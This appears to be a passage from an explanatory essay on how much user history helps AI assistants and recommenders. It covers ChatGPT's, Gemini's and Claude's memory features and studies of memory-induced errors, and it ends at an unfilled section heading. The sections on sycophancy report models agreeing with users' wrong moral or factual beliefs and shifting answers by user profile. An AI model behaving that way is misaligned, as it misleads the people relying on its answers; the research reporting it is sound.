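More data about a user is useful only if it reflects lasting interests. Li, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, studied Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site whose users are all AI agents. They used nine weeks of activity to predict which new forums each agent would post or comment in during the tenth. A list of the ten most popular forums included 2.3 percent of these on average. Matrix factorization, which estimates each agent's tastes, identified 1.5 percent. The best method, which recommends forums that attract the same agents, was not statistically significantly better than the popularity list.

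Personalization did no better for agents with long histories, so short histories do not seem to explain its poor results, even though most agents had been active in only a few forums. Among the 1,228 agents with at least 100 interactions, matrix factorization identified 0.24 percent of the new forums and the forum-overlap method identified 0.84 percent. Recommending popular forums also worked better than matrix factorization for this group. All the methods did worse on these agents than on others, partly because the test excluded forums that an agent had already joined.

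Reliability rises with the number of signals only if users differ in what they want. If all the agents wanted the same things, every difference between their records would be noise, and reliability would stay at zero however much they posted. The best estimate for each agent would then be the population average, which here means the popular forums. Li, Han and Zhang suggest that the agents may lack stable preferences, since many could be running on the same language models and the agents keep little memory between sessions. The researchers could not test this explanation because they could not see how the agents were set up.

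For this reason, the Moltbook result is weak evidence about whether long histories help people. There is some evidence that they don't always help. Kaur and colleagues cite earlier work in which a standard recommender improved as histories got longer, while language models given the same task got worse.

### Who bears the cost of exploration

A service can learn about a newcomer faster by *exploring*, that is, by recommending something other than its current best guess. In the film example, it could show the drama, with a predicted rating of 3.7, instead of the hit, at 4.3. The system learns something useful if the user loves the drama, but otherwise the user has wasted an evening. A lender that experiments with an applicant who has little credit history risks its own money, whereas the user bears most of the risk of a recommender's experiments.

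In *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) looked for the point at which more exploration stops helping a user. They used historical data from MovieLens and the music service Last.fm, and sorted recommendation lists into bands by how varied the lists were. One of their measures of benefit was how often a list contained the item the user chose next. A user reached saturation at the first band that brought no improvement over the previous one. Users with short histories tended to reach saturation earlier than users with long ones.

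If this is right, a service that adds the same amount of novelty to everyone's recommendations does the most harm to the people it knows least. But nobody in the study saw these lists, so it could not observe whether people got tired of them. The definition of saturation could also produce the result by itself. Someone with only a few recorded choices will often have no successful recommendations in either of the first two bands. The second band is then no improvement over the first, so this person counts as saturated immediately.

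Even if newcomers tolerate exploration as well as anyone else, they will get more of it, because a service has little reason to experiment on people whose tastes it already knows. Unless it can ask newcomers what they like, they will receive most of the experimental recommendations. Those who stay may get better recommendations later, but those who leave after a week have put up with an experiment that mainly benefits the next newcomers with similar tastes.

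## Persistent memory and heavy use in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

People who are new to a chat assistant can say what they want in words, which a film service rarely lets them do. But the language model behind the assistant doesn't change when someone talks to it. Without added storage, every new conversation starts from the same point, so A's 36 messages would stop mattering once those chats end, and A and B would get equally impersonal service. *Persistent memory*, meaning information about a user that an assistant keeps and uses across conversations, can improve the service for both of them, but it helps A far more.

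### How assistants store information about a user

A language model bases each reply on its training and on its *context*, the text that the software feeds into it. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025) explains that an assistant can follow a conversation because the software attaches earlier messages, or summaries of them, to each new prompt. A new chat normally starts without that record, but persistent memory brings some of it back.

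The simplest form of memory is a saved note, such as "the user is vegetarian", which the software adds to later prompts. Notes are easy to check and correct, but they miss most of what people reveal in passing, because a note is saved only if the user asks for it or the system flags a remark as worth keeping when it is made.

With retrieval, the software searches the stored chats themselves when a new request arrives and adds relevant passages to the prompt. It compares meanings instead of exact words, so it can find an old chat that names a camera when someone asks about "my photography setup". It is less likely to find a complaint about a stuffy hotel room when the same person asks for a sightseeing plan.

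Between conversations, background synthesis addresses that problem by reading many old chats and writing a profile of the user. It can combine hints that are each too weak to save as a note, so it gets more out of a long history than the other two methods do. The last source is connected accounts, such as email, photos and files, which may contain years of evidence from before a person first used the assistant.

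Users can also write standing instructions, which the software adds to every prompt. Anthropic, which makes Claude, invites users to list their preferences this way. These instructions can help a newcomer as much as an established user, if the newcomer knows what to write.

Sampson and Bogen describe two further methods. *User modeling* sums up each person's behavior as a string of numbers, much as a recommender system does, so the assistant could draw on data about people who resemble B. But it is hard to tell what the numbers represent. Developers can also *fine-tune* the assistant's model by training it further on selected examples. They mostly do this for whole groups of users or specialist fields, although they could conceivably do it for one person.

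### ChatGPT from saved notes to "dreaming"

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 and launched it that April. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives the example of a parent who mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish. When the parent later asks for help with a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, acknowledges that this first system wrote notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. It retained only what it wrote down, and many notes went out of date.

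In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls *dreaming*, that reads a user's chat history and picks out what to remember without being asked. The first version only supplemented the saved notes, and OpenAI says it was never good enough to replace them. OpenAI told subscribers that ChatGPT would become more useful the more they used it, which makes heavier users' advantage over lighter users a selling point.

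The June 4, 2026 version of ChatGPT's memory is meant to replace the old list of notes with a summary of the user. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the summary as a prose profile with sections on subjects such as work, hobbies and travel. The system revises it over time, so a note that someone is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that they went. Users can read and correct the summary, or return to the old list.

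A long history doesn't affect every answer. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT doesn't retain every detail and looks for personal context only when this is likely to improve a response. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe Fast answers, a feature from April 2026 that responds to common factual questions without using memory, so a long history gives a user no advantage when asking for the Seven Wonders of the World, for example.

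### OpenAI's examples with and without memory

OpenAI illustrates the 2026 system with pairs of answers to the same request. In the first pair, a diver asks what to buy so that an underwater camera can control its flash automatically. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list and explains that the camera, housing and flash must all be compatible. With memory, it identifies the user's camera, housing and two types of flash, and recommends a specific trigger. It also warns that probably no single trigger will work automatically with both types.

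This is a large improvement, but B could get most of it by typing one more sentence, because the missing facts are few and a plain statement of what someone owns contains almost no noise. Memory saves A from typing those facts. It helps more when a user wouldn't have realized that the housing mattered.

The second pair is harder for a newcomer to match. The user wants a plan for a few free days in Singapore after a work trip. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests the waterfront, Chinatown, food halls and perhaps the beaches of Sentosa. With memory, it sets aside a whole day for wildlife parks, including one that opens at night, because the user likes photographing animals. It also drops Sentosa, treats strong air conditioning as essential and advises against food halls on the first night because the user dislikes cramped seating.

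Few people would think to mention how they feel about seating when they ask for an itinerary. An assistant can learn such preferences over many conversations, which takes time B hasn't had. The plan made without memory is still decent. It is roughly what the average visitor would want, and a traveler who enjoys food halls and beaches might prefer it.

The third pair instead shows that the new memory is better than the old one. A user back home in California asks for takeout that is still open. With stale memory, ChatGPT recommends all-night restaurants in Singapore, while the improved system recommends places near the user's home. An assistant with no memory would not have assumed the user was in Singapore. It could have asked for a location, or used the device's location if the user had chosen to share it, so the pair does not show that the new memory is better than none.

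OpenAI chose all three examples to promote its product. They are useful for understanding how memory can help, but they don't show how often it does.

### What OpenAI's memory tests compare

OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT recalls facts about a user, follows the user's preferences and takes account of the passage of time. A response passes the recall test if it correctly uses the fact about the user that the prompt requires. The Decoder reports that success on this test rose from 41.5 percent with the 2024 system to 67.9 percent in 2025 and 82.8 percent in 2026. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4 to 71.3 percent, and the score for taking account of time rose from 52.2 percent in 2025 to 75.1 percent in 2026.

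These figures compare versions of the system, not users with more or less history. The recall test applies only when the person has already revealed the relevant fact. B has revealed almost nothing, so even a score of 100 percent would not show how well ChatGPT serves B. OpenAI's comparison also covers only the memory available to Plus and Pro subscribers.

The table uses the assistant example from the start to estimate roughly what better memory might do for different users. It shows each person's expected loss when a new conversation begins, treating the recall scores as the chance that each signal from an earlier conversation survives in memory. This probably overstates how much is remembered, since passing hints are easier to lose than the facts in a test.

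| Chance that each earlier signal survives | Newcomer (1 earlier signal) | Occasional user (6) | Heavy user (36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no memory) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 41.5% (2024 score) | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 67.9% (2025 score) | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| 82.8% (2026 score) | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

On these assumptions, the first memory system creates a gap of 0.7 between the newcomer and the heavy user. Later improvements hardly change this gap, because the heavy user already had more signals than the system needed and the newcomer had almost none to lose. The occasional user gains most from the upgrades after 2024, about 0.19, compared with 0.10 for the heavy user and 0.08 for the newcomer. Better memory therefore brings occasional users closer to heavy users but leaves newcomers behind both.

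The table assumes that an assistant can use a long history as easily as a short one. In practice, it may have more trouble finding the relevant remark among thousands of others, which would reduce the heavy user's advantage. A proper test would use the same version of the assistant and the same requests, and vary only how much of each person's history the assistant could use. The flight-booking experiment with Gemma was similar, but its histories contained at most five choices, far less than two years of conversations.

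### Who gets more memory

OpenAI has usually given better memory to paying users first. Free users had access to saved notes by September 2024. In April 2025, Plus and Pro subscribers got a version that could draw on all their past conversations. That June, free users got what OpenAI called a "lightweight" version, which used recent conversations for short-term continuity, while subscribers kept the longer-term version. In May 2026, OpenAI improved how ChatGPT uses subscribers' past chats and, where available, their files and Gmail.

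The June 2026 system followed the same order, starting with Plus and Pro users in the United States. OpenAI said that free users and other countries would follow over the next few weeks, which was possible because it had cut the computing power needed to serve free users to about a fifth of its previous level. On June 12, the rollout was still under way across plans and countries. OpenAI has not announced its completion in the release notes up to October 30, and the help page still includes a warning that memory features vary by plan and region. Some free users may well have the new system by now, but OpenAI has not said that all of them do.

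Subscribers also got twice as much memory capacity in June. OpenAI doesn't explain how it measures capacity, but the comparison seems to be with what subscribers had before. If so, the increase matters mainly to people with long histories. In the assistant example, A's expected loss is 0.25 with a memory that can hold 12 signals and 0.14 with one that can hold 24. B has only one signal, so B doesn't benefit from the extra room on either plan.

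The limit on standing instructions affects newcomers more, because long instructions are one of the few ways for a new user to make up for a missing history. In July 2026, OpenAI raised the limit from 1,500 to 5,000 characters for Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education users. The announcement doesn't mention free users or those on Go, a cheaper paid plan. These groups include some of the people who could benefit most from longer instructions.

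Free users have been able to connect some other sources of information sooner. They could connect health records from the start of the US rollout in July 2026. A feature that reads users' financial accounts opened to Pro subscribers in May, Plus subscribers in June and free users in October. But Computer History, an optional feature that records what people do in other apps and websites on their Macs, is available only to Pro, Business and Enterprise users.

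These differences make the earlier distinction between access and knowledge less clear. Someone who has used free ChatGPT every day for two years has revealed a lot about their interests, but an assistant with lightweight memory uses only some of it. This person is closer to A in what they have revealed but closer to B in how well the system can serve them. Their problem is easier to fix than a thin credit file, because their old chats still exist and a better memory system could read them.

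A simple comparison of free and paying users wouldn't show how much of the difference in service comes from memory, because the model also varies by plan. In October 2026, OpenAI assigned GPT-6 Sol to Plus and Pro users in ordinary chats and GPT-6 Luna to free and Go users.

### Gemini and years of Google data

In the examples so far, an assistant gathers information about a person as they use it. Google can skip much of this process with Personal Intelligence, a feature launched in January 2026 that lets its assistant Gemini draw on a person's Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search data. The feature is off by default, and users choose which apps to connect. At launch, it was available only to paying subscribers in the United States with personal accounts, although Google planned to extend it to more countries and to free users.

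In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), the Google vice president in charge of the Gemini app, describes using Gemini at a tire shop. He asked what size of tire his minivan needed, and Gemini also suggested all-weather tires because it had found family road trips to Oklahoma in his photos. It then read his license plate number from another photo and used his email to work out which version of the van he owned. For a spring vacation, it suggested an overnight train journey and board games based on the family's interests and past trips.

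As Woodward acknowledges, any chatbot could have looked up the tire size for someone with no Google data. That person could also have described their usual driving and got similar advice about all-weather tires. They would have had to walk back to the car for the license plate number. They would have lost most on the vacation, because a family's tastes are much harder to summarize than the make of its van.

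Two people can therefore open Gemini for the first time on the same day, and Gemini can have far more information about one than the other. One has 15 years of email and photos with Google, while the other keeps theirs with another company or has few digital records. Cold start here depends more on a person's history with Google than on their history with Gemini. Woodward presents the data already at Google as an advantage, and it is one for the first person.

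Years of data can contain less information than their volume suggests. Woodward gives the example of a parent who appears in hundreds of photos at a golf course. Gemini might conclude that the parent loves golf, when they are only there for their son. The earlier calculations assumed that the noise in each signal was independent and so averaged out, but these photos all mislead for the same reason, so adding more of them doesn't correct the error.

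If signals share a common error with variance 1, as well as their independent noise, 36 of them leave an expected loss of 0.53, compared with 0.1 when all the noise is independent. They then reduce the loss slightly less than four independent signals would. The parent could improve Gemini's estimate more by typing that they don't like golf.

Woodward's account is a personal anecdote from someone responsible for the product. It shows what kinds of information Gemini can use, but Google's announcement contains no measurement of how much better the answers are for people with more data.

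### Whether established Claude users get better results

Anthropic (2026) compared new and established users in *Learning curves*, a report in its Economic Index series. The company sampled a million conversations from February 5 to 12, 2026, on its Claude.ai website and through the interface that developers use to build Claude into other software. It counted people as established if they had signed up at least six months earlier and as new otherwise.

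Established users were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. They were also 7 points more likely to be using Claude for work. Their typical requests included AI research and manuscript revisions, while newer users more often wanted haikus, sports scores or ideas for party food. Some of the difference in success could reflect which tasks Claude does well.

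Anthropic therefore compared people within the same narrow task, such as corporate financial analysis, and the difference fell to about 3 points. It rose to about 4 when the researchers also controlled for the version of Claude, the type of use and the user's country. The gap is modest, but neither the choice of task nor these other factors seem to explain most of it.

Anthropic finds user skill the most intriguing explanation. People may learn what to ask for, what background to provide and when to push back. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, established users were 8.7 points less likely to hand Claude an instruction and leave it to finish the job, and they more often went back and forth with it. This fits the idea that people learn from experience, but people who signed up early could also have worked this way from their first day.

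The second possibility is self-selection. Early adopters are more likely to be programmers or others with technical habits. Comparing them with newer users on the same task doesn't remove this difference, because two people can ask for a financial model when only one knows what a good one looks like.

Survivorship could produce a similar gap even if people who joined at different times were alike and nobody improved. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who join in the same week, half have needs that suit Claude and succeed 80 percent of the time, while the other half succeed 60 percent of the time, for an average of 70 percent. Six months later, 400 of the first half are still using Claude but only 150 of the second. If those who stay are equally active, their average success rate is now 74.5 percent. That is 4.5 points higher than the rate for a new intake with the original mix, and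 about the size of the gap Anthropic reports. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot see people who signed up a year ago and have since left.

The remaining explanation is that Claude has better information about established users. The report doesn't isolate this effect, because its comparisons don't control for whether a person used memory, wrote standing instructions or continued a project from an earlier chat. Sign-up date is also a poor measure of how much someone has revealed. A person who joined a year ago and came back twice has revealed less than someone who joined last month and writes every day.

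Anthropic also relied on Claude to judge from each transcript whether the conversation had succeeded, and this could bias the results in either direction. Established users may state their goals more clearly, or more often say when something has worked, which could make their successes easier to recognize and inflate the measured gap. But Claude might also count a conversation as a success when a newcomer leaves quietly with a wrong answer, which would make the real gap larger than the measured one.

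More importantly, a judge who sees only the transcript can't compare the answer with interests that the user never mentioned. The judge would probably pass the general plan for Singapore, because it answers the request competently and nothing in the conversation would show that it's a poor plan for the wildlife photographer. A good memory helps largely in such cases. Anthropic's 4 points could overstate the effect of Claude's knowledge of its users, because they include skill and selection, but could also understate it, because the judge would miss much of the benefit.

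An experiment could separate these causes. ChatGPT already lets people start a temporary chat with or without personalization. A company could switch volunteers between these two settings at random, compare the answers each person gets, and have them rate the results. Each person's skills and reasons for staying would be the same in both settings, so the difference would be the effect of memory. The company could also see how that effect grew with the length of a person's history.

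## When a remembered profile makes answers worse

In the assistant example, an extra signal about a person never raises their expected loss, because every signal concerns the setting the assistant has to choose and the assistant weights each one correctly. Real assistants with persistent memory can also add facts about a user to an unrelated request. If those facts change the answer anyway, a user the assistant knows well can get a worse answer than a new user would.

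### Questions with the same answer for every user

In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect using questions from the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding, which psychologists wrote for people. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will get a promotion, and the test-taker must say what he is most likely to feel. The correct answer is joy, whoever is asking, because the question is about Kevin. The researchers asked annotators whether people from very different backgrounds would answer each question differently, and dropped nine questions for which at least 20 percent of the judgments were yes, leaving 33.

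They then wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of 30 user profiles. In one pair, the advantaged user holds an endowed chair in history at an Ivy League university, while the disadvantaged one teaches at three community colleges and sells plasma to pay library fees. The researchers tested 15 models, putting one profile at a time into a model's instructions as if an assistant had remembered it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of those models.

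| Model | No profile | Advantaged profile | Disadvantaged profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.91 | 80.10 | 77.37 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.85 | 64.91 | 62.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.85 | 81.62 | 76.57 |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.73 | 74.81 | 75.58 |
| Ministral 8B | 72.73 | 72.73 | 73.84 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.64 | 69.92 | 69.49 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.64 | 58.69 | 65.56 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost about 11 points when it had an advantaged profile and only 3 more when the profile was disadvantaged, so most of the loss came from having a profile at all. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the two profiles was larger than the drop from adding the advantaged one. Both models would have given their best answers to a new user with an empty memory.

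Seven of the 15 models had a statistically significant gap between the two versions. Six of those did better with the advantaged profile, while Qwen2.5 7B did almost 7 points worse with it. GPT-OSS 20B did better with either profile than with none, and the profiles made no significant difference to Qwen3 4B or Ministral 8B. The researchers read the reasoning that some models wrote out before making mistakes and found that most had given the user's background too much weight.

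A second experiment used simpler profiles that varied only age, gender, religion and race. Mistral Large V2 was about 6 points less accurate for Muslim users than for Christian ones. On a related test of emotional advice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave worse advice to women than to men, while Qwen3 4B, when set to reason first, gave slightly better advice to women. No group got worse answers from every model.

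These results come from only 33 questions. Each question is worth 3 points, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gap between the two kinds of profile is less than one question. Repeating the questions with 30 profiles shows how much the profiles matter, but not whether other questions would produce the same gap. Newer models had also superseded the ones tested by the time Fang and colleagues published the paper at the ACL conference in July 2026.

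The researchers also tried to correct the problem by training models on good and bad answers to general questions, each paired with a random user profile. A good answer had to be correct, unaffected by the profile, and explicit that the profile was irrelevant. Gemma-2-2B, a very small Google model, had scored 5.5 points higher with advantaged profiles. After training on 500 examples, it scored 2.3 points higher with disadvantaged ones. Its score on the emotional questions rose from 53.3 to 63.7 percent, but its instruction-following score fell from 59.5 to 55.4 percent. Qwen-3-1.7B's gap shrank from 1.7 to 0.4 points, and its instruction following also got slightly worse.

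A model that learns to call personal facts irrelevant may ignore them even when they matter. The emotional test could not detect this, because none of its questions depended on the user's background.

### Preferences that apply to only some requests

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tests both kinds of mistake. Its benchmark, RPEval, pairs everyday requests with remembered preferences that should determine the answer, shape only part of it, or have no effect. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for music to help them sleep. The memory system retrieves the preference because it and the request are both about music, and the assistant recommends fast tracks.

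Human annotators recognized irrelevant preferences 86 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for DeepSeek-V3, 28 percent for GPT-4.1, 12 percent for GPT-5 and 6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. The models did this poorly even though the researchers had told them to judge whether each memory applied. The three larger models did much better when a preference should determine the answer, recognizing this 82 to 96 percent of the time. The models' written answers also rarely ignored a preference that mattered.

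The task was much harder when it involved several preferences at once. People judged every preference correctly in 73 percent of these cases, while GPT-5 did so in 2 percent. This is a problem for heavy users, whose long histories give an assistant more irrelevant preferences to sort through.

Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but their results don't show a clear pattern. GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4.1, yet the smallest model did worst of all when there was only one preference. The percentages also overstate the harm to users, because a model that wrongly treats a preference as relevant to part of its answer might only add an unnecessary song to a good list.

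The researchers propose that the model consider how a user with each possible intention would have phrased the request. For example, someone who wanted energetic music would be unlikely to ask for help sleeping. They report that this method fixed nearly 80 percent of a set of bad answers from a commercial assistant.

### Agreement with what the user already thinks

Language models often tell people what they seem to want to hear, even when it is wrong. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. A model that remembers a person's views has more of them to agree with.

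In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten stories about personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the storyteller to be in the wrong. Each story ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?". The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

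With no information about the user, the models gave sycophantic answers from 30 percent of the time (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 73 percent (GPT 4.1 Mini). The table shows the estimated change in this rate, in percentage points, when a model had a student's full conversations or a short profile distilled from them.

| Model | Full conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +12 | +45 |
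| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | No significant change | No significant change |

Better knowledge of the students doesn't seem to explain these increases. In the two models the researchers checked, sycophancy was not significantly related to how accurately the model had inferred a student's personality. Three models also became more agreeable after reading unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the user. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which could explain some of its larger effect.

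With political explanations, better knowledge of a person did lead to more mirroring. The students rated how closely an explanation of a policy matched their own views. Giving the model their conversations made no significant difference on average, but the match was closer when the model had inferred their politics accurately. Some people might want mirroring, but it doesn't help someone trying to understand the other side.

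In March 2026, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues at Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses, tested newer models in *Recalling Too Well*. They simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morality. They fed each conversation into three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, which developers can add to any language model. Then they asked a new question on which the belief pointed to the wrong answer. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2. The last column is the share of moral questions that it answered correctly without any context but on which it then switched to the answer the user's belief favored.

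| What GPT-5.2 had | Correct, science and medicine | Correct, moral questions | Switched to the user's wrong answer, moral questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 87.9% | 94.8% | n/a |
| Full earlier conversation | 87.9% | 89.7% | 5.7% |
| Zep memories | 85.7% | 78.6% | 18.1% |
| MemOS memories | 86.3% | 62.3% | 34.3% |
| Mem0 memories | 85.7% | 55.7% | 41.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched its answer on 1.6 percent of moral questions with the full conversation and on 40.2 percent with Mem0. These questions had only two possible answers, so with Mem0 the model did little better than chance. The effect on science and medicine questions was much smaller.

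The extracted memories harmed answers much more than the full conversation did, although the conversation contained everything in them and more. Memory systems tend to store what the user claimed and discard the assistant's objections. With Mem0, the rate of switching was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's moral claim (43.7 percent) or criticized it (42.1 percent). If the user then admitted the mistake, the rate fell to 6.9 percent.

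The wording around the memories matters too. With a minimal prompt, replacing the extracted memories with the full conversation cut the rate of switching on moral questions from 27.7 to 12.6 percent. Presenting the same conversation as a set of memories raised the rate to 21.4 percent. This makes it more plausible that the instructions in the student study also contributed to the results.

Bensal and colleagues deliberately gave their users wrong views. When a user was right instead and the model had initially been wrong, stored information corrected 72 to 87 percent of the moral answers and 38 to 43 percent of the scientific ones. GPT-5.2 had few moral mistakes to correct because it already got 95 percent of those questions right. A rough calculation from its results with Mem0 suggests that a user's remembered moral opinions would have to be right about nine times in ten to improve the model's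 overall accuracy.

The problem is at least partly fixable. Replacing Mem0's extracted memories with a prose summary that kept both sides of the conversation cut switching from 41.0 to 12.8 percent. Accuracy on a separate test of remembered facts rose from 73.6 to 75.7 percent. However, the researchers expect such summaries to get worse as histories grow, because their version had no way to reconcile new information with old.

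Another paper from Writer, *The Price of Agreement* (2026), tested models on financial questions after planting an analyst's profile or workspace note that contradicted the correct answer. The planted text did more harm than a user openly disputing the model's answer. According to Writer's *How personalized context quietly degrades AI accuracy* (2026), the eight models made more mistakes when the note was in the prompt. When they retrieved it with a software tool, as they would with a real memory system, they were less likely to mention the conflict, so a user who didn't see it would have no reason to doubt the answer.

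People tend to like answers that agree with them, so their ratings may not reveal these mistakes. An experiment that switched memory on and off at random would therefore need some questions with known answers as well as the volunteers' ratings.

### Which personal facts people want an assistant to use

People want some facts about themselves to affect some answers and not others. In *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues surveyed 1,200 people in the United States about 60 possible requests. Two thirds wanted a personalized answer about what to make for dinner, but only 21 percent wanted one when asking for simple Python code.

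Black respondents wanted race to affect the answers to 16.7 percent of requests, compared with 11.1 percent for white respondents. Women wanted gender to affect 23.0 percent, compared with 19.9 percent for men. Black respondents and women were also more worried than white respondents and men about both generic and stereotyped answers. Wang and colleagues call this a double bind, since personalization risks stereotypes, but without it people get answers designed for somebody else.

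The researchers also had 800 people put standard questions to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts in April and May 2025. ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of the 387 people who got an answer about cuisines, and Ethiopian food to four. It recommended Grindr, a dating app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, two of whom identified as queer men. For most other requests, Wang and colleagues found more personalization than people wanted. That finding is weaker because they counted any unusual recommendation as personalized, and chatbots' answers also vary at random.

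Their study also suggests that explicit profiles, like those Fang and colleagues wrote for *The Personalization Trap*, may exaggerate what happens with real users. When the researchers told GPT-4o mini that the user was Black, it recommended the film *Black Panther* every time. In the field study, only one of 400 ChatGPT users got that recommendation, although half of them were Black. But ChatGPT's memory now includes a written profile of the user, which makes it closer to Fang and colleagues' setup than it was in early 2025.

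Users would struggle to fix all this with instructions. When Wang and colleagues asked people to write rules for when a chatbot should personalize, 22 percent ruled it out for work and 9 percent wanted it only for work. Many of the other rules were too vague to apply. Of the ChatGPT users, 68 percent did not know that it kept a list of memories about them, including more than half of those whose list had entries.

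### When more knowledge means better service

The assistant example shows how much depends on using memory selectively. Suppose the assistant also applies its remembered estimates to requests that have nothing to do with A's and B's usual settings. On these requests, the expected loss is 1.9 for A and 1.2 for B, while it would be 1 for either of them if the assistant ignored its memory. A loses more because the assistant is more confident about A, so its guess for A is further from the average. On related requests, their losses are still 0.1 and 0.8.

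If half of all requests are unrelated, both users lose 1 on average, and memory helps neither of them. If more than half are unrelated, A gets worse service than B. In the half-and-half case, an assistant that could recognize the unrelated requests and ignore its memory for them would reduce A's average loss to 0.55 and B's to 0.9, so this ability helps A, the user with the long history, more than it helps B.

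Relevant information must also be current. A remembered trip to Singapore is useful until the user flies home, but after that it leads the assistant to suggest takeout in the wrong city. Users can help by saying when something has changed, as the simulated users did when they admitted a mistake, but they can't correct a memory they don't know exists.

Even a relevant, up-to-date fact about a user can affect the wrong part of an answer. A's preference for short explanations is good evidence about how long an answer should be. A's belief that a medicine is harmless may be a reason to explain the risks more carefully, but it is poor evidence about the medicine. In The Scholarly Kitchen in September 2026, Avi Staiman and Hong Zhou proposed that AI systems keep preferences about presentation separate from users' beliefs and past conclusions. They also suggested asking the same question with and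 without memory. If only the length and tone change, the assistant is probably making good use of what it knows about A, but if the facts change too, the newcomer may be getting the better answer.

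## Users whose language or culture the system reads poorly

An assistant may understand a person poorly even if they write to it every day. It may handle their language badly, miss a politely worded request, or fill in missing details by assuming another country's customs. In the model, this person would have as many signals as A, but each would be noisier.

*Legibility* is how easily a system can read a person's interests from the traces and language available to it. The idea comes from *Seeing Like a State* (1998), in which the political scientist James Scott argues that premodern states knew very little about the people they ruled. To tax and conscript them, officials introduced permanent surnames, standard measures and land surveys, which made local life easier for outsiders to read.

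In Cato Unbound's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), Scott revisits the book and describes a road between Durham and Guilford in Connecticut, which the state calls Route 77. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, because they most need to know where it goes. But four other nearby towns have their own "Durham Road", so an ambulance dispatcher couldn't find someone who had crashed on "the Durham Road".

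Local names confuse only people from elsewhere, so the names are not at fault. In the same way, how well an AI assistant understands a user depends on the assistant as much as on the user. Someone in Chennai whose hints confuse an assistant may be perfectly clear to their neighbors.

The people Scott describes often had good reasons to stay hard to read. Tuscans were slow to cooperate with a census in 1427 because they knew it would help the state collect revenue. A person asking an assistant for help is usually more like the crash victim. The economist Brad DeLong argued similarly in his reply to Scott's essay that states can't protect people they can't see.

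### When an assistant takes hints literally

Speech recognition software may mistranscribe an unfamiliar accent or dialect before the message reaches the language model. The model may also be less capable in the user's language. *Multilingual Datasets for Custom Input Extraction and Explanation Requests Parsing*, a 2025 paper on chatbots that explain other AI models' predictions, found that language models recognized users' requests satisfactorily in English but struggled in Chinese and Telugu.

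An assistant can also understand every word a user says and still misread what the user means. *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 578 items in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, all written by native speakers. In one, a Hindi speaker answers an invitation with "dekhte hain, try karungi" ("let's see, I'll try"). Native speakers recognize a polite refusal, but the models predicted that she would come. In another, a customer in a clothing store asks for "the middle one", meaning the middle-priced suit at 5,000 rupees. Several models picked the 3,000-rupee suit because they went by the order in which the speakers had mentioned the suits.

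These failures don't show that models miss more hints in Hindi than in English, because the test has no English counterpart. Its writers also removed items that a model could answer from surface clues. Many items are things people say to friends and relatives, and users may be blunter with a chatbot.

Still, people do hint to assistants. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) describes three common kinds of hint: indirect requests for information, indirect requests for guidance or action, and remarks that convey a feeling or judgment. Singh and colleagues also cite Korean research that found a substantial gap between how well people and models understand indirect speech.

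Models break text into small units called tokens. The three systems that Singh and colleagues measured used 2.8 to 4.4 tokens per word for Tamil and Malayalam, compared with 1.7 to 2.0 for Hindi and Punjabi. A persistent memory with room for a fixed number of tokens therefore holds fewer words of Tamil than of Hindi. It doesn't necessarily hold less information, because Tamil and Malayalam pack more into each word.

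Taking hints literally causes harm that more messages don't correct, unlike ordinary noise. Suppose polite users express only half the distance between their ideal setting and the average, and the assistant takes each message at face value. After 36 messages, their average expected loss is 0.39, compared with 0.1 for A. Users who wrote directly would reach the same loss after about six messages. The polite users' average loss never falls below 0.25, however many messages they send.

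An assistant with information about this habit could double each reading. This would also double the noise, but the loss would then keep falling toward zero as more messages arrived.

### Indian and American writers with the same AI suggestions

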